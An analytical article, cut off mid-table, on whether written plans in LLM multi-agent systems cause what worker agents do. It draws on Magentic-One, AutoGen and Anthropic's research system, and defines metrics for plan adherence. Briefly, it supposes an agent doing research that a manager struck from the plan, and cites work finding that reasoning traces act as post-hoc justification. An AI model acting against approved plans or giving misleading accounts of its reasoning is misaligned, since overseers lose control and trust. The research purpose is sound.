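# Whether written plans in language-model multi-agent systems drive what the agents do together

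## Written plans and what it means for one to drive a group of agents

Many systems built on large language models divide a task among several agents, one of which writes a plan for the others. People who run such a system often read the plan to learn what the system is about to do. But the plan may not be the reason for what the agents then do, and we need to define some terms to ask precisely whether it is.

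A large language model takes in text and continues it. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, for instance to search the web or run code, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and writes its next request. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of a product that runs on the company's Claude models, defines agents in nearly these words. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-agent systems, adds memory to the definition, with a short-term store for the current conversation and a long-term one that lasts across sessions.

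At each call, the model can use only its training and the text in its context window, which has a fixed limit measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Agents in the same system usually have separate windows, so one agent can't see another's notes or plans until software copies them into its window.

The orchestrator is the agent that writes the plan, assigns the work and decides who acts next. A worker receives an assignment and acts on it, with tools or with text. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement from Microsoft, with one orchestrator and four specialised workers. The orchestrator first lists the facts it has, the facts it needs and some guesses. It then writes a plan in ordinary language that sets out the steps in order and names an agent for each. After that it works in a loop, answering five questions on every turn: whether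 the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should go next, and what instruction that agent should get.

The instruction is the delegation message that a worker receives. It may contain all of the plan, part of it or none. In *ODSA* (2026), a problem-solving system with one orchestrator and many short-lived workers, each worker receives only the problem and the single action assigned to it. A worker can therefore carry out its part of a plan it has never read. An orchestrator may have no way to act except by directing workers. The lead agent in *Agents that Matter* (2026) has no tools for acting on its environment, so its plan can take effect only through the workers.

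In a planner-executor pipeline, which is the more general design, one model call writes the plan and other calls carry out its steps. The same model may do both. Much of the research concerns a single agent that follows its own plan or one from its developer. A trajectory is the record of a run, with all its messages, actions and observations.

### A plan for three workers

Suppose a firm asks for a report on whether to sell electric bicycles in a neighbouring country. The orchestrator writes this plan:

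1. Worker A finds out what competing bicycles cost.
2. Worker B finds out which laws apply to their import and sale.
3. Worker C drafts the report from the findings of A and B.

It sends each worker a delegation message. An hour later, the trajectory shows that A collected prices, B read statutes and C wrote a report that drew on both. The trajectory matches the plan on every line. This match could have come about in at least four ways.

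The obvious sense of "drive" is that the plan caused the behaviour. The orchestrator copied step 1 into the message it sent to A, A's model read it, and A searched for prices. If the plan had given A the legal research, A would have looked up the law instead.

Alternatively, the task and the models' shared training may have caused both the plan and the behaviour. A report of this kind needs research on prices and law, and that research has to come before the writing. If A also has a price database among its tools, and B a legal one, the three workers might well divide the job this way without a plan. In that case the orchestrator, perhaps a copy of the same model, predicted the division of labour but did not cause it. What agents do on a task when they have no plan is their default workflow, and it can look much like a plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied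 SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software, with four different models. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. When the researchers deleted this plan from the agent's instructions, most runs with Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order, with some other steps in between. GPT-5 mini kept a subset of the phases and often left out the reproduction test, while two DeepSeek models largely went straight from finding the code to patching it. So for Devstral-small, much of the match between plan and behaviour would exist even if nobody had written the plan. The agent's current situation can also produce a match. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, point out that a single agent's correct action may follow from its latest observation and not depend on the earlier plan.

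The plan may also have changed to fit what happened. Say A's searches fail, and B comes across a price list while reading about import duties. The orchestrator then edits step 1 to make B responsible for prices. The final plan matches the trajectory perfectly, but only because the orchestrator changed it to match what the agents had already done. Real systems do revise their plans mid-run. *MadAgents* (2026) has a separate agent, the Plan-Updater, that turns the orchestrator's requests into a new version of the plan, which then goes into the shared conversation. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator rewrites the plan once the team has been stuck for too many turns. Such revisions are sensible, and a revised plan may well drive everything that comes after it, but it cannot have driven what the agents did earlier.

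Lastly, program code may have forced the match. If a script starts A and B and waits for both to return their findings before starting C, then C cannot start early, however its model interprets the plan. *E³-Orch* (2026) works this way. Its orchestrator splits an objective into subtasks with dependencies, and a subtask runs only once its dependencies are satisfied. A plan is enforced if code imposes its order or assignments, and advisory if agents can read it but no code enforces it. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, reports a related distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic drew between "workflows", where predefined patterns orchestrate the models, and "agents", where the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

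Enforcing the order of work with a script may or may not involve the plan. If the script reads the order from the orchestrator's text, changing the text changes the order, even if no worker has read it. If a programmer fixed the order in advance, the text has no effect on it. In either case, the script can make C wait, but it can't make A look up the right prices.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, show how much enforcement can affect whether an agent's actions match its plan. Working mostly with single agents, they gave a general-purpose executor a plan only as context and checked whether it completed the steps in order. It did so in about 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They did not score order in the same way for the enforced runs, because the code guarantees the order there and a perfect score would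 only reflect that.

### Adherence is not plan effect

Let *B(p)* be the trajectory the group follows under plan *p*. Adherence is how closely *B(p)* matches *p*, whatever the reason for the match. Plan effect is the difference between *B(p)* and *B(q)*, where *q* is another plan, or no plan, and everything else stays fixed.

How often agents follow a plan doesn't show how much the plan affects what they do. Suppose C waits for both sets of findings, as step 3 of the bicycle plan requires, in 95 of 100 runs. Adherence to that step is 95%. We then delete the requirement from the plan and from C's message, and run the system another hundred times. If C still waits in 94 runs, the plan had almost no effect on the waiting. If C waits in only 40, the effect is 55 percentage points. The first hundred runs are the same in both cases, so the effect can't be measured from them alone.

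A plan can also affect an agent that follows it poorly. Suppose A's instructions call for prices from ten shops, and A stops after four. If A would have checked only one shop without the plan, the plan still made a difference. Liu and colleagues found something like this with their single agents. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan less than the other models did, but without the plan it repaired substantially fewer bugs and its trajectories became smaller.

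*OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing energy in buildings, measured adherence in a true multi-agent case and found that specialist agents followed the orchestrator's plan in 82.7% of 2,650 test cases. Every case had a plan, so the figure doesn't show how often the specialists would have picked the same tools from the request alone. *OptAgent* also reports a mean accuracy of 52.5% when specialists followed the plan and a 26.2% drop when they deviated, which it attributes to the specialists' own reasoning. That reasoning may be the cause, but adherence also varied with the size of the specialist model, from 77.9% for the smallest to 87.9% for one of the larger tiers, so the runs with and without deviations also differ in their mix of model sizes. A request that is hard to interpret could also cause both a deviation and a wrong answer.

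### Three questions that come apart

The question "Does the plan work?" conflates three separate things: whether the plan changes what the workers do, whether their actions match it, and whether the plan improves the result.

A plan can change what agents do, and they can follow it closely, yet the results can be worse. If step 1 had directed A to an out-of-date catalogue, A would have ruined the report by following it. Liu and colleagues found such cases among their single agents. Each of the four models repaired some bugs only when it had no plan: 23 for DeepSeek-V3, 11 for DeepSeek-R1, 28 for Devstral-small and 34 for GPT-5 mini. Much of this was chance variation between runs, and the counts fall to 4, 7, 16 and 4 once the researchers allow for it. In the cases they inspected by hand, the standard plan called for a test that reproduced the bug, but the agent wrote a faulty test and then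 kept trying to satisfy it without making progress. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though the researchers worry that it may have seen the answer in training. They also found that a plan with a phase missing could do more damage than no plan.

Workers can also follow their instructions literally and still produce a poor result together. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave workers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker researched the 2021 car-industry chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This is an engineering anecdote, and Anthropic reports no controlled comparison, but A and B could plausibly do the same if both received the message "research the bicycle market".

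Better results may not come from following the plan more closely. When Oota and colleagues replaced their general-purpose executor with programs that enforced the plan's structure, success rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on a set of real software bugs. But some of these programs also revise the plan as they go, or try several candidate plans and keep the most promising attempt, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

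### What people take plans to be

Builders of these systems mostly treat plans as working instructions. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to an external memory because its context window cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. Saving the plan would be of little use unless later decisions depended on it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the general argument about single agents in *Verify Before You Commit*. A chatbot's explanation of its answer may be disposable, but an agent's reasoning is stored in memory and used in later steps, so errors in it spread to the agent's actions.

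*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) offers some support for this. Among language-model agents at a simulated poker table, the action contradicted the agent's stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But this is close to the easiest possible case, because the agents were rivals with no shared plan and the same model stated each decision just before acting. The decisions were less consistent with the reasoning that preceded them. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the decision contradicted a rule that the model had just restated correctly.

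A more sceptical view holds that plans are plausible justifications. Yuan and colleagues report this view too, citing earlier work which found that plans "may not causally determine outcomes". In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced a single agent to accept a premise that denied human-caused climate change. Its final answer was still almost identical to the original (a similarity score of 0.97), and the paper concludes that the reasoning trace was a "post-hoc justification layer". This is only one case, and any current model can give the standard answer to the question. It also concerns an agent's reasoning to itself, whereas a plan sent to other agents before work begins cannot literally be an after-the-fact justification of their work. Such a plan may still describe a course that training and the task had already settled, or somebody may edit it later to fit what the agents did.

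Others regard plans as helpful context that agents need not follow. Fourney and colleagues write that Magentic-One's plan serves "more as a hint", which neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly, and Liu and colleagues call the plans of programming agents "only advisory and without enforcement". On this view, a plan helps by keeping the goal and the relevant considerations in the model's context. The DeepSeek-R1 result fits this view rather well, since the model followed the plan only weakly but performed much worse when the plan was removed.

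Each of these views implies a different result if the orchestrator swapped A and B in the bicycle plan. If plans are working instructions, A would research the law. If they are justifications, A would still use its price database. If they are context, the research may get better or worse without changing in the way the swap specifies. The answer may differ between systems, and even between lines of one plan. For example, workers might take their assignments from the text but work out the order from the task.

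The answer matters to anyone who relies on a plan to predict or control a system. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user and the orchestrator agree on a plan before any work starts, and a new plan needs the user's approval. Suppose the bicycle firm's manager strikes out step 2, the legal research, because the company's lawyers have advised against sending its intentions to an outside legal database. If the plan drives the workers, the deletion stops the search, but if B's habits drive B, B may do the research anyway. In that second case, the plan would still have predicted B's work very well on every earlier occasion, when nobody had asked for anything unusual.

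## Tracing how the plan reaches the workers

When the bicycle firm's manager strikes out the legal research, the deletion can stop worker B only if there is a route from the plan to B. B might read the plan. The orchestrator might read it when writing B's delegation message or deciding whether to call B. Or a program might read the plan and start only the workers listed there. If none of these routes exists, we can conclude without an experiment that the plan didn't cause what B did, however closely B's work matches it.

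A diagram of how the plan reaches the workers starts from a record of the exact text that went into each model call. The diagram has an arrow from the plan to a worker only if all or part of the plan appears in that worker's input. The record also includes who wrote the text, who or what chose the worker to act next, and what the surrounding code does regardless of the model's answer.

The plan's wording often changes before it reaches the workers. Suppose step 1 of the plan is to find out what competing bicycles cost, and A receives the message "list the retail prices of ten popular models". The message passes on step 1 but adds the number ten, so if A then checks exactly ten models, that is because of the message rather than the plan.

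### Magentic-One, turn by turn

Fourney and colleagues built Magentic-One on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for exchanging messages between agents. Magentic-One has four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal contains no language model and executes whatever code or command it receives, so a plan can influence it only through what another agent sends it.

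The orchestrator works in two nested loops and keeps a document for each. The outer loop's document, the task ledger, holds the facts, the guesses and the plan. The guesses let the model record uncertain information from its training without treating it as established. The orchestrator writes the plan last, using the rest of the ledger and a description of each worker.

In the inner loop, the progress ledger holds the orchestrator's latest answers to its five questions. The orchestrator delegates through the last two answers, which name the next agent and give its instruction. It writes these answers with both the task ledger and the conversation so far in its context, so the plan is only one influence on the instruction. If the plan assigns the next step to FileSurfer, but WebSurfer has just reported that the document is really a web page, the orchestrator can call WebSurfer again. Microsoft's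 source code for the AutoGen version raises an error if the progress ledger lacks a required answer or names an invalid next speaker. Fourney and colleagues describe no check that the speaker is the one named in the plan.

The orchestrator also keeps a stall counter, which goes up whenever the orchestrator answers that the team is looping or not making progress. Once the count passes a limit, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the facts and guesses, and revises the plan. The software then clears every agent's context and restarts the inner loop under the new plan. The limit was two in the published experiments. The AutoGen version sets it at three by default and ends the run after 20 turns. Code compares the counter with the limit, but the count depends on the model's answers, so a model that keeps classifying repetition as progress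 will never trigger a new plan.

A run with two revisions therefore has three plans, and each action has to be compared with the plan in force when the agent took it. Because the contexts are cleared, what the agents learned under the old plan reaches the next round mostly through the ledger, if the orchestrator recorded it there.

One model may write the plan and another act on it. In one configuration, OpenAI's o1-preview ran the orchestrator's outer loop, which wrote the plan, while GPT-4o apparently ran the inner loop, which decided at each turn what to do about the plan.

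Microsoft illustrates the system with a task in which Coder reads a program from an image and ComputerTerminal runs it, which prints a web address. WebSurfer opens the address and finds a second program, which Coder and ComputerTerminal handle in the same way. No agent can open the address until the first program has printed it, so the agents would have to take these steps in this order even if the orchestrator had written no plan.

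### Which agents see the full plan

The orchestrator certainly reads the Magentic-One plan. Several details suggest that the workers do too, although the paper never states this outright. Fourney and colleagues compare the plan to chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) "for the agents", in the plural. They expect that agents might fall back on the ledger's guesses when stuck. They also clear the agents' contexts because the plan may change, which makes most sense if those contexts contain the old plan.

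The AutoGen code and Microsoft's documentation both suggest, but don't prove, that every worker receives the ledger. In the code, the orchestrator has a message channel for the whole group as well as one for each participant, so it can broadcast. The documentation for the current version describes Magentic as having the same architecture as a group chat, and in Microsoft's group chats every agent receives the full conversation before its turn. Logging the complete input to each worker's first call after a new plan would show whether the ledger is included.

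The three workers that use a language model probably have the whole plan in their context, next to the instruction they have just received, so the plan can reach them both directly and through the orchestrator. Deleting the plan from WebSurfer's context blocks only the direct route, because the orchestrator still reads the plan when it writes WebSurfer's instructions.

WebSurfer probably gains little from knowing the plan's later steps anyway, because it turns each specific request into a single browser action and reports the new state of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to technical support by telephone, where the orchestrator knows what to do but can't touch the computer.

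### Group chats and pipelines

In AutoGen's ordinary group chat, nobody has to write a plan. AG2's *GroupChat*, which documents the original AutoGen design, describes a manager that picks an agent to speak and broadcasts the reply to all the others. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* documents a later version, in which a model sets the order of work by picking each speaker after reading the conversation and the agents' names and descriptions. Fourney and colleagues compared their own orchestrator with a plain group chat, and performance dropped by 31% without the full ledgers.

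Microsoft's tutorial adds an optional planner to such a chat. The agents must find the Miami Heat's top scorer in 2006–2007 and work out how his rebounds changed between the next two seasons. The planner writes a plan that assigns three searches to a web agent and one calculation to an analyst. Every agent receives every message, so the planner's message is both the written plan and the delegation message. The token counts in the log are consistent with this. The web agent's first prompt was 317 tokens, which leaves room for the planner's 169-token message, the question and the agent's own instructions.

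The web agent searched for the top scorer and then looked up his rebounds for both seasons, as the plan required. But the user's question, which was also in the agent's context, mentions the same two seasons, so these steps can't show whether the agent used the plan or the question.

The agent also broke its instruction to make only one search call at a time, requesting both rebound searches at once. This is one tutorial run with mock tools, so it doesn't show how often agents break such instructions. But Microsoft evidently didn't choose the run to show a failure, since the tutorial's text describes the agent as searching "one at a time".

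The tutorial also has two versions of a rule about the planner, one given as an instruction in a prompt and the other enforced by code. In the first run, the selector's prompt instructs it to make sure that the planner has assigned tasks before the others start, but the model may not follow the instruction. For another run, the programmers add a short function that gives the planner the next turn whenever another agent has just spoken, so the planner speaks after every worker regardless of which agent a model would have selected. The function controls who speaks next but not what they do. In that run, the planner assigned both rebound searches in one message, and the web agent again made them together.

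A simple planner-executor pipeline doesn't need a manager. Code prompts a model for a plan, splits the reply into steps and calls a worker for each one in turn. The programmer decides whether a worker receives the whole plan or only its own step. In *ODSA*, each worker receives only its own step, so the rest of the plan can't influence it directly. Oota and colleagues gave their general-purpose executor the entire plan as context, which left the order of the steps up to the model. So two systems can both fit the description "one model plans and another executes" even though only one has code that enforces the order.

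Microsoft no longer adds features to AutoGen, and the front page of the *AutoGen* repository refers new users to its successor, the Microsoft Agent Framework. The framework keeps AutoGen's designs, and all of them became stable in both supported languages in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Developers can choose from sequential, concurrent, group chat, handoff (where agents pass control directly to one another) and Magentic patterns. Microsoft recommends the sequential or concurrent pattern for work that should stay deterministic. With Magentic, "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call", within limits that developers set on rounds, stalls and resets.

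Magentic also lets a person approve the plan or ask for changes before work starts. This review is on by default in the .NET version and off in the Python one. Even after approval, the manager can call the agents in any order and any number of times. Microsoft's framework makes these runs easier to trace by emitting an event with the text of each new plan, and another on every round with the chosen agent and its instruction. Developers can therefore store each instruction next to the plan that was in force.

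### Anthropic's research system

In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, the workers share much less. Each worker, which Anthropic calls a subagent, has its own task and context window. Anthropic mentions agents retrieving a stored plan when they near their context limit, but never describes subagents reading the lead agent's plan. The delegation message is the only route the account describes from the plan to a worker.

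This helps to explain why vague delegation did so much harm. The subagents that duplicated each other's searches on the semiconductor shortage had no shared plan to show them who was covering what. Anthropic's remedy was to give each subagent a fuller message with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. Lecture slides from UT Austin compare a vague message with a bounded one. In the vague message, the subagents' task is to research the topic of subagents, report what matters and be thorough. In the bounded one, the task is to find measured costs of agent teams in official Anthropic sources, report at most five claims with a supporting passage for each, and stop at three sources. Such a boundary can partly substitute for a shared plan, because the subagent learns which parts to leave alone, even though it doesn't learn who is doing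 them.

Cause and effect are easier to follow in this system because the lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it continues. While a batch runs, the lead agent can't steer the subagents and they can't coordinate with each other, so a revised plan can affect only the next batch. Anthropic presented this waiting as a bottleneck and expected to move towards asynchronous agents. A worker's behaviour could then depend on messages that arrive partway through its task.

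Even here, text other than the lead agent's plan could be steering the work. Anthropic's developers wrote effort rules into the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. If a plan calls for three subagents and three run, the developers' rule may have caused both. The subagents also plan for themselves, thinking after each tool result to refine the next query, so a worker may follow its own plan closely while departing from the lead agent's.

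Agents may also share information outside their messages. Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of output, such as code or reports, to an external store and send the lead agent only a reference, so that information isn't lost in retelling. If other agents can open the store, they can get information that a log of messages won't include, so the drawing needs an arrow for this route.

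Anthropic also warns that small changes to the lead agent can change how subagents behave in ways that are hard to predict. So the lead agent influences the subagents, but not necessarily through the plan. A change to the lead agent could alter its delegation messages without changing the plan.

### Advice or enforcement

Developers who want to make their agents follow a plan have to decide how much of it to put into code. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a prompt can never guarantee compliance, because a language model samples its output, including its decisions about what to do next, from a probability distribution. A better prompt or a stronger model makes the right decision more likely but never certain, and the small chances of error accumulate over a long task. If a model picks the right next step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected,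 it will get through 50 steps without a mistake in about 60% of runs. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 95%.

Their example task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model that runs this loop itself may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, whereas three lines of code will fetch all eight. They add that putting more rules in the prompt doesn't reliably help, because past some point the rules compete for the model's attention.

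I think this is hard to dispute as a claim about guarantees, but it is weaker as a claim about how well a system will work. Agents can recover from errors, and Magentic-One's progress questions are meant to catch them, though a model answers those questions too, so errors become rarer without disappearing. The guarantee that code offers is also narrow. Code can ensure that a check runs before a file is saved, but it can't ensure that the model doing the check notices the mistake. Qi and colleagues also allow a program to ask the model which stage should come next and to branch on the answer. The model's text then still steers the run, but only among options the programmer wrote. They report that their design succeeded on 86.8% of a set of computer-use tasks, against 72.1% for the same model on a public leaderboard, but the two systems may differ in more than what controls the loop.

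Anthropic argues for leaving workers room to adapt. In open-ended research, nobody can list the right steps in advance, because what an agent finds early changes what it should look for next. Suppose worker A discovers that the main competitor has stopped selling bicycles and now rents them out by the month. If A sticks to retail prices, it will leave out what the firm most needs to know. Anthropic therefore tries to give its agents heuristics, such as starting with broad searches and narrowing down later, rather than rigid rules. It still uses ordinary code for retries and regular checkpoints.

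Qi and colleagues accept that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with a model in charge, and limit their claim to work whose structure is known. Many tasks contain both kinds of work. The bicycle firm knows before it starts that the report needs both sets of findings, so it can have code hold C back until they arrive. It doesn't know which shops are worth checking, so it can leave that to A. Code then enforces the plan's line about C, while the line about A is advisory, so "the agents followed the plan" means something different for each.

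### Who sees what in the bicycle example

Suppose the firm's orchestrator sends each worker a separate message, much as Anthropic's lead agent does. Suppose also that, before anyone saw a plan, a programmer wrote a script that starts A and B together and starts C once both have reported.

| Text or decision | Orchestrator | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's request | reads it | doesn't see it | doesn't see it | reads a copy |
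| The full plan | writes it | doesn't see it | doesn't see it | doesn't see it |
| Step 1 (prices) | writes it | reads a paraphrase | doesn't see it | doesn't see it |
| Step 2 (law) | writes it | doesn't see it | reads it word for word | doesn't see it |
| Step 3 (report) | writes it | doesn't see it | doesn't see it | reads it word for word |
| A's findings | reads them | writes them | doesn't see them | reads them |
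| B's findings | reads them | doesn't see them | writes them | reads them |
| When the worker starts | has no say | script: at once | script: at once | script: after A and B report |

The table shows that A never saw step 2, so A's reason for not covering the law can't have been that the plan gave it to B. A may have left it out simply because the message it received was about prices. The plan could still have influenced A indirectly, because the orchestrator wrote that message after dividing up the work.

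For the same reason, A and B can't have used the plan to adjust to each other during the run. Neither could see the full plan or the other's findings. If their results fit together, the cause must be something else, perhaps how the orchestrator worded the two messages or habits the models share from training.

The script would have held C back under any plan, even one that had C starting immediately, so step 3 did not cause C to wait either.

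The manager's deletion of step 2 can reach B only if she makes it before the orchestrator writes B's message, since it has to reach B through that message. The script will start B even if she deletes the step in time, so what B does will depend on what the orchestrator sends in place of the legal research. If she deletes the step after B has started, the change can't reach B, even if the interface shows her an updated plan without the legal research.

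If the firm moved the same workers into a group chat, they would all see the full plan and any findings already posted. A might then have skipped the law because the plan assigned it to B. Only the explanation of C's waiting would still be ruled out. But "reads it" in the table means only that the text was in the worker's context, whether or not the worker used it.

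## Scoring how closely the agents' actions match the plan

Once we know which text each agent received, we can score adherence. Experiments that measure plan effect need such a score to detect whether behaviour changed when the plan did, but the score alone doesn't measure plan effect.

Organisations compared work with plans long before language models existed. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking (2025)* describes the usual method, in which analysts compare a log of what happened with a model of the intended process and compute a "fitness" score for each run. A company's process model usually stays the same while staff work through a case, but an orchestrator may rewrite its plan several times an hour.

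### Fixing the version of the plan

In the earlier case, B came across the prices that A couldn't find, and the orchestrator then reassigned step 1 to B. Suppose B copied out the prices at 10:30 and the orchestrator edited the plan at 10:40.

This run scores 3 out of 3 against the final plan, because the assigned worker did each step. But at 10:30 the plan still assigned the prices to A, so the run scores 2 out of 3 against the version in force at the time. The edit raised the score from 67% to 100% without changing what any agent did. An orchestrator that rewrites its plan after every surprise could get a perfect score on any run.

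Scoring everything against the original plan has the opposite fault, because it penalizes agents for following revised instructions. If A reports that the main competitor now rents out its bicycles, and the orchestrator tells A to collect monthly rates instead, A should get credit for collecting them.

We need to save every version of the plan with a timestamp and compare each action with the latest version that could have reached the agent before it acted. Steps that a worker finished under an old version still count as finished. If the orchestrator withdraws a step before anyone starts it, we remove it from the list of steps to score. We should count these withdrawals separately, because an orchestrator can raise its score by withdrawing steps that are about to fail.

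### Splitting the plan and matching actions to it

Next, we split the plan into steps we can check against the log. "Worker B finds out which laws apply" is too vague, so we rewrite it as "B opens an official source on import law and reports at least one rule." Step 3 contains two checkable claims, that C starts after A and B have reported and that the draft uses both sets of findings. We drop lines such as "consider the market carefully" because they leave no trace in the log. We should report how many lines we drop, because if it is seven out of ten, the score covers only a small part of the plan.

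Actions rarely match steps one to one. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail? (2026)* has useful labels for the possible matches, although it uses them to compare human-written plans with model-written ones. A step may have a direct match, a partial match, a match spread over several smaller steps, or no match at all. If A's message calls for a search of ten shops, ten separate searches are a match in smaller steps, and four searches are a partial match. Before we read the runs, we should decide whether a partial match counts.

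The simplest score compares the first action with the first step, the second action with the second step, and so on. *AI Agent Systems (2026)*, a survey, gives such a formula, dividing the number of matches by the length of the plan or of the run, whichever is shorter. An example from Oota and colleagues shows why this is too crude. A single agent in a simulated house planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It went to two countertops, took the mug from the second, and did the rest in order. The extra trip made every later action one place late, so the formula gives 1/6, whereas an agent that walked to the countertop and then stopped would score 1/1.

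A better score has to allow extra actions between planned steps but still penalise missing steps. It should also measure coverage, order and extra actions separately, since each can go wrong without the others.

### Coverage, order and extra actions in one metric

Liu and colleagues defined such a metric for their programming agents, each of which worked alone. Their rules label each action with a letter for the phase of the standard plan it belongs to. Inspecting files is navigation (N). Writing or running a new test before any edit to the application's code is reproduction (R), editing that code is patching (P), and writing or running a new test after the edit is validation (V). Other actions, such as running the project's existing tests, get labels outside the plan.

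Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases in it, and *S* the set of phases that appear in the trajectory. Let *i*₁ to *i*ₘ be the positions at which each planned phase first occurs, listed in the plan's order. Then:

- Plan phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|
- Plan order compliance: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m
- Plan phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|
- Plan compliance: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

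PPC is the share of planned phases that happened at all. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the largest number of positions we can keep, in their original order, so that each is higher than the one before. PPF falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work the plan doesn't include. PC is the geometric mean of the other scores, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another.

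In one of the paper's examples, the agent tried to reproduce the bug (R) in steps 1 to 4 and only then looked through the code (N). In the plan's order (N, R, P, V), the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Dropping the 5 leaves three of the four in increasing order, so POC is 3/4. All four phases occurred and nothing else did, so PPC and PPF are both 1. PC is therefore the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, but the agent's patch failed.

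In another example, the agent navigated in steps 1 to 3, patched the code in step 4 and submitted its work. It skipped two of the four phases, so PPC is 0.5. It completed the other two in the right order, but POC is also 0.5 because its denominator is still four. PC is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

A skipped phase lowers the score twice, once through coverage and once through order. Extra work lowers it less. An agent that completes the plan and also runs the existing tests has a PPF of 4/5 and a PC of about 0.93, whether it runs them once or fifty times, because PPF counts kinds of action. Repeating a planned phase doesn't lower the score, because only the first occurrence counts. In a third example, the agent edited and tested its patch a second time, and the run still complied fully.

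The labeling rules also fix part of the order in advance. A new test counts as reproduction (R) only before the first edit and as validation (V) only after it. If the rules are applied as written, R always comes before P and V always comes after it, so only navigation can be out of place under the standard plan. A high POC is therefore weaker evidence that the agents followed the plan.

Reporting the parts of the score as well as the total shows how an agent departs from the plan. Under the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 almost never strayed outside the planned phases (its PPF was 0.99) but often skipped some, while Devstral-small covered the phases in order and added others. Liu and colleagues advise against trying to maximise compliance, because an agent may have good reason to adapt its plan.

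### Scoring a team

We can apply the metric to any plan by defining phases for it, but it treats the trajectory as the work of one agent. In the bicycle plan, A and B start together, so either agent's first action may be logged first. If B's is, the first occurrences are 2, 1 and 3, and POC falls to 2/3 and PC to about 0.87, although nothing went wrong. For a team, we should replace the numbered order with the dependencies the plan requires. Here, both kinds of research must come before the draft.

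The metric also doesn't measure who did each step or whether the results reached the agent that needed them. In the run where B found the prices, a length limit could cut them off the end of B's report, and C could then fill the gap with prices its model learned in training.

| What we score | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | the team researched prices and law, and drafted a report | 3/3 |
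| Order | C drafted after both kinds of research | 2/2 |
| Fidelity | no kind of work outside the plan | 3/3 |
| Assignment | B found the prices, which were A's job | 2/3 |
| Handoffs | the legal findings reached C, but the prices didn't | 1/2 |

Coverage, order and fidelity are all perfect, so PC is 1. Yet the firm would receive a report with prices that no agent on the team had looked up.

*MS-Eval (2026)*, a benchmark for delegation, measures some of this. It counts how often the main agent fails to delegate a task that needs another agent, and how often it delegates one that doesn't. It also compares the agents that the main agent used with those that annotators expected, using precision (the share of the agents used that were expected) and recall (the share of the expected agents that were used). We can take the expected agents from the written plan instead of from annotators. But all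 three workers were active in the bicycle run, so comparing names alone would give a perfect score. Comparing pairs of worker and step gives 2/3 for both precision and recall, because the run has "B, prices" where the plan has "A, prices".

*AI Assurance (2026)*, a guide to testing business systems, proposes measuring the share of handoffs in which the receiving agent has the right task, scope and constraints. The measurement has to include the delegation messages, because a worker can follow its message perfectly and still not do what the plan called for.

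Adding agents doesn't necessarily lower an ordinary adherence score. In *OptAgent*, the specialists followed the orchestrator's plan in 82.6% of single-agent tasks and 83.1% of multi-agent tasks. But a score that doesn't check handoffs can stay level even if findings get lost between agents.

### How often agents keep to a plan that nobody enforces

Oota and colleagues tested whether models follow the steps of their own plans in order. The model first picks one of four planning modes. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and a sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, each with smaller steps. A search plan lists several alternative ways to do the task.

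The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the model has no written plan and works in a ReAct loop, where it reasons, acts and reads the result, one step at a time. In the second, the same loop runs with the model's plan in its context, but no code enforces the plan. In the third, code sends the task to a program built for the chosen mode, and that program controls the order of work. Of these programs, only the hierarchical one has an orchestrator with workers, so most of the evidence concerns single agents.

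The tasks came from four benchmarks: 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 1,341 web tasks in Mind2Web, 204 in WebArena and 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and the researchers repeated most runs with three random seeds.

A program called a verifier scores the unenforced plans. It removes lines with nothing to carry out, then matches each remaining step to an action, using rules for each benchmark. It allows any number of extra actions between steps, but counts a plan as kept only if every step has a match in the right order. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the three models.

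| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
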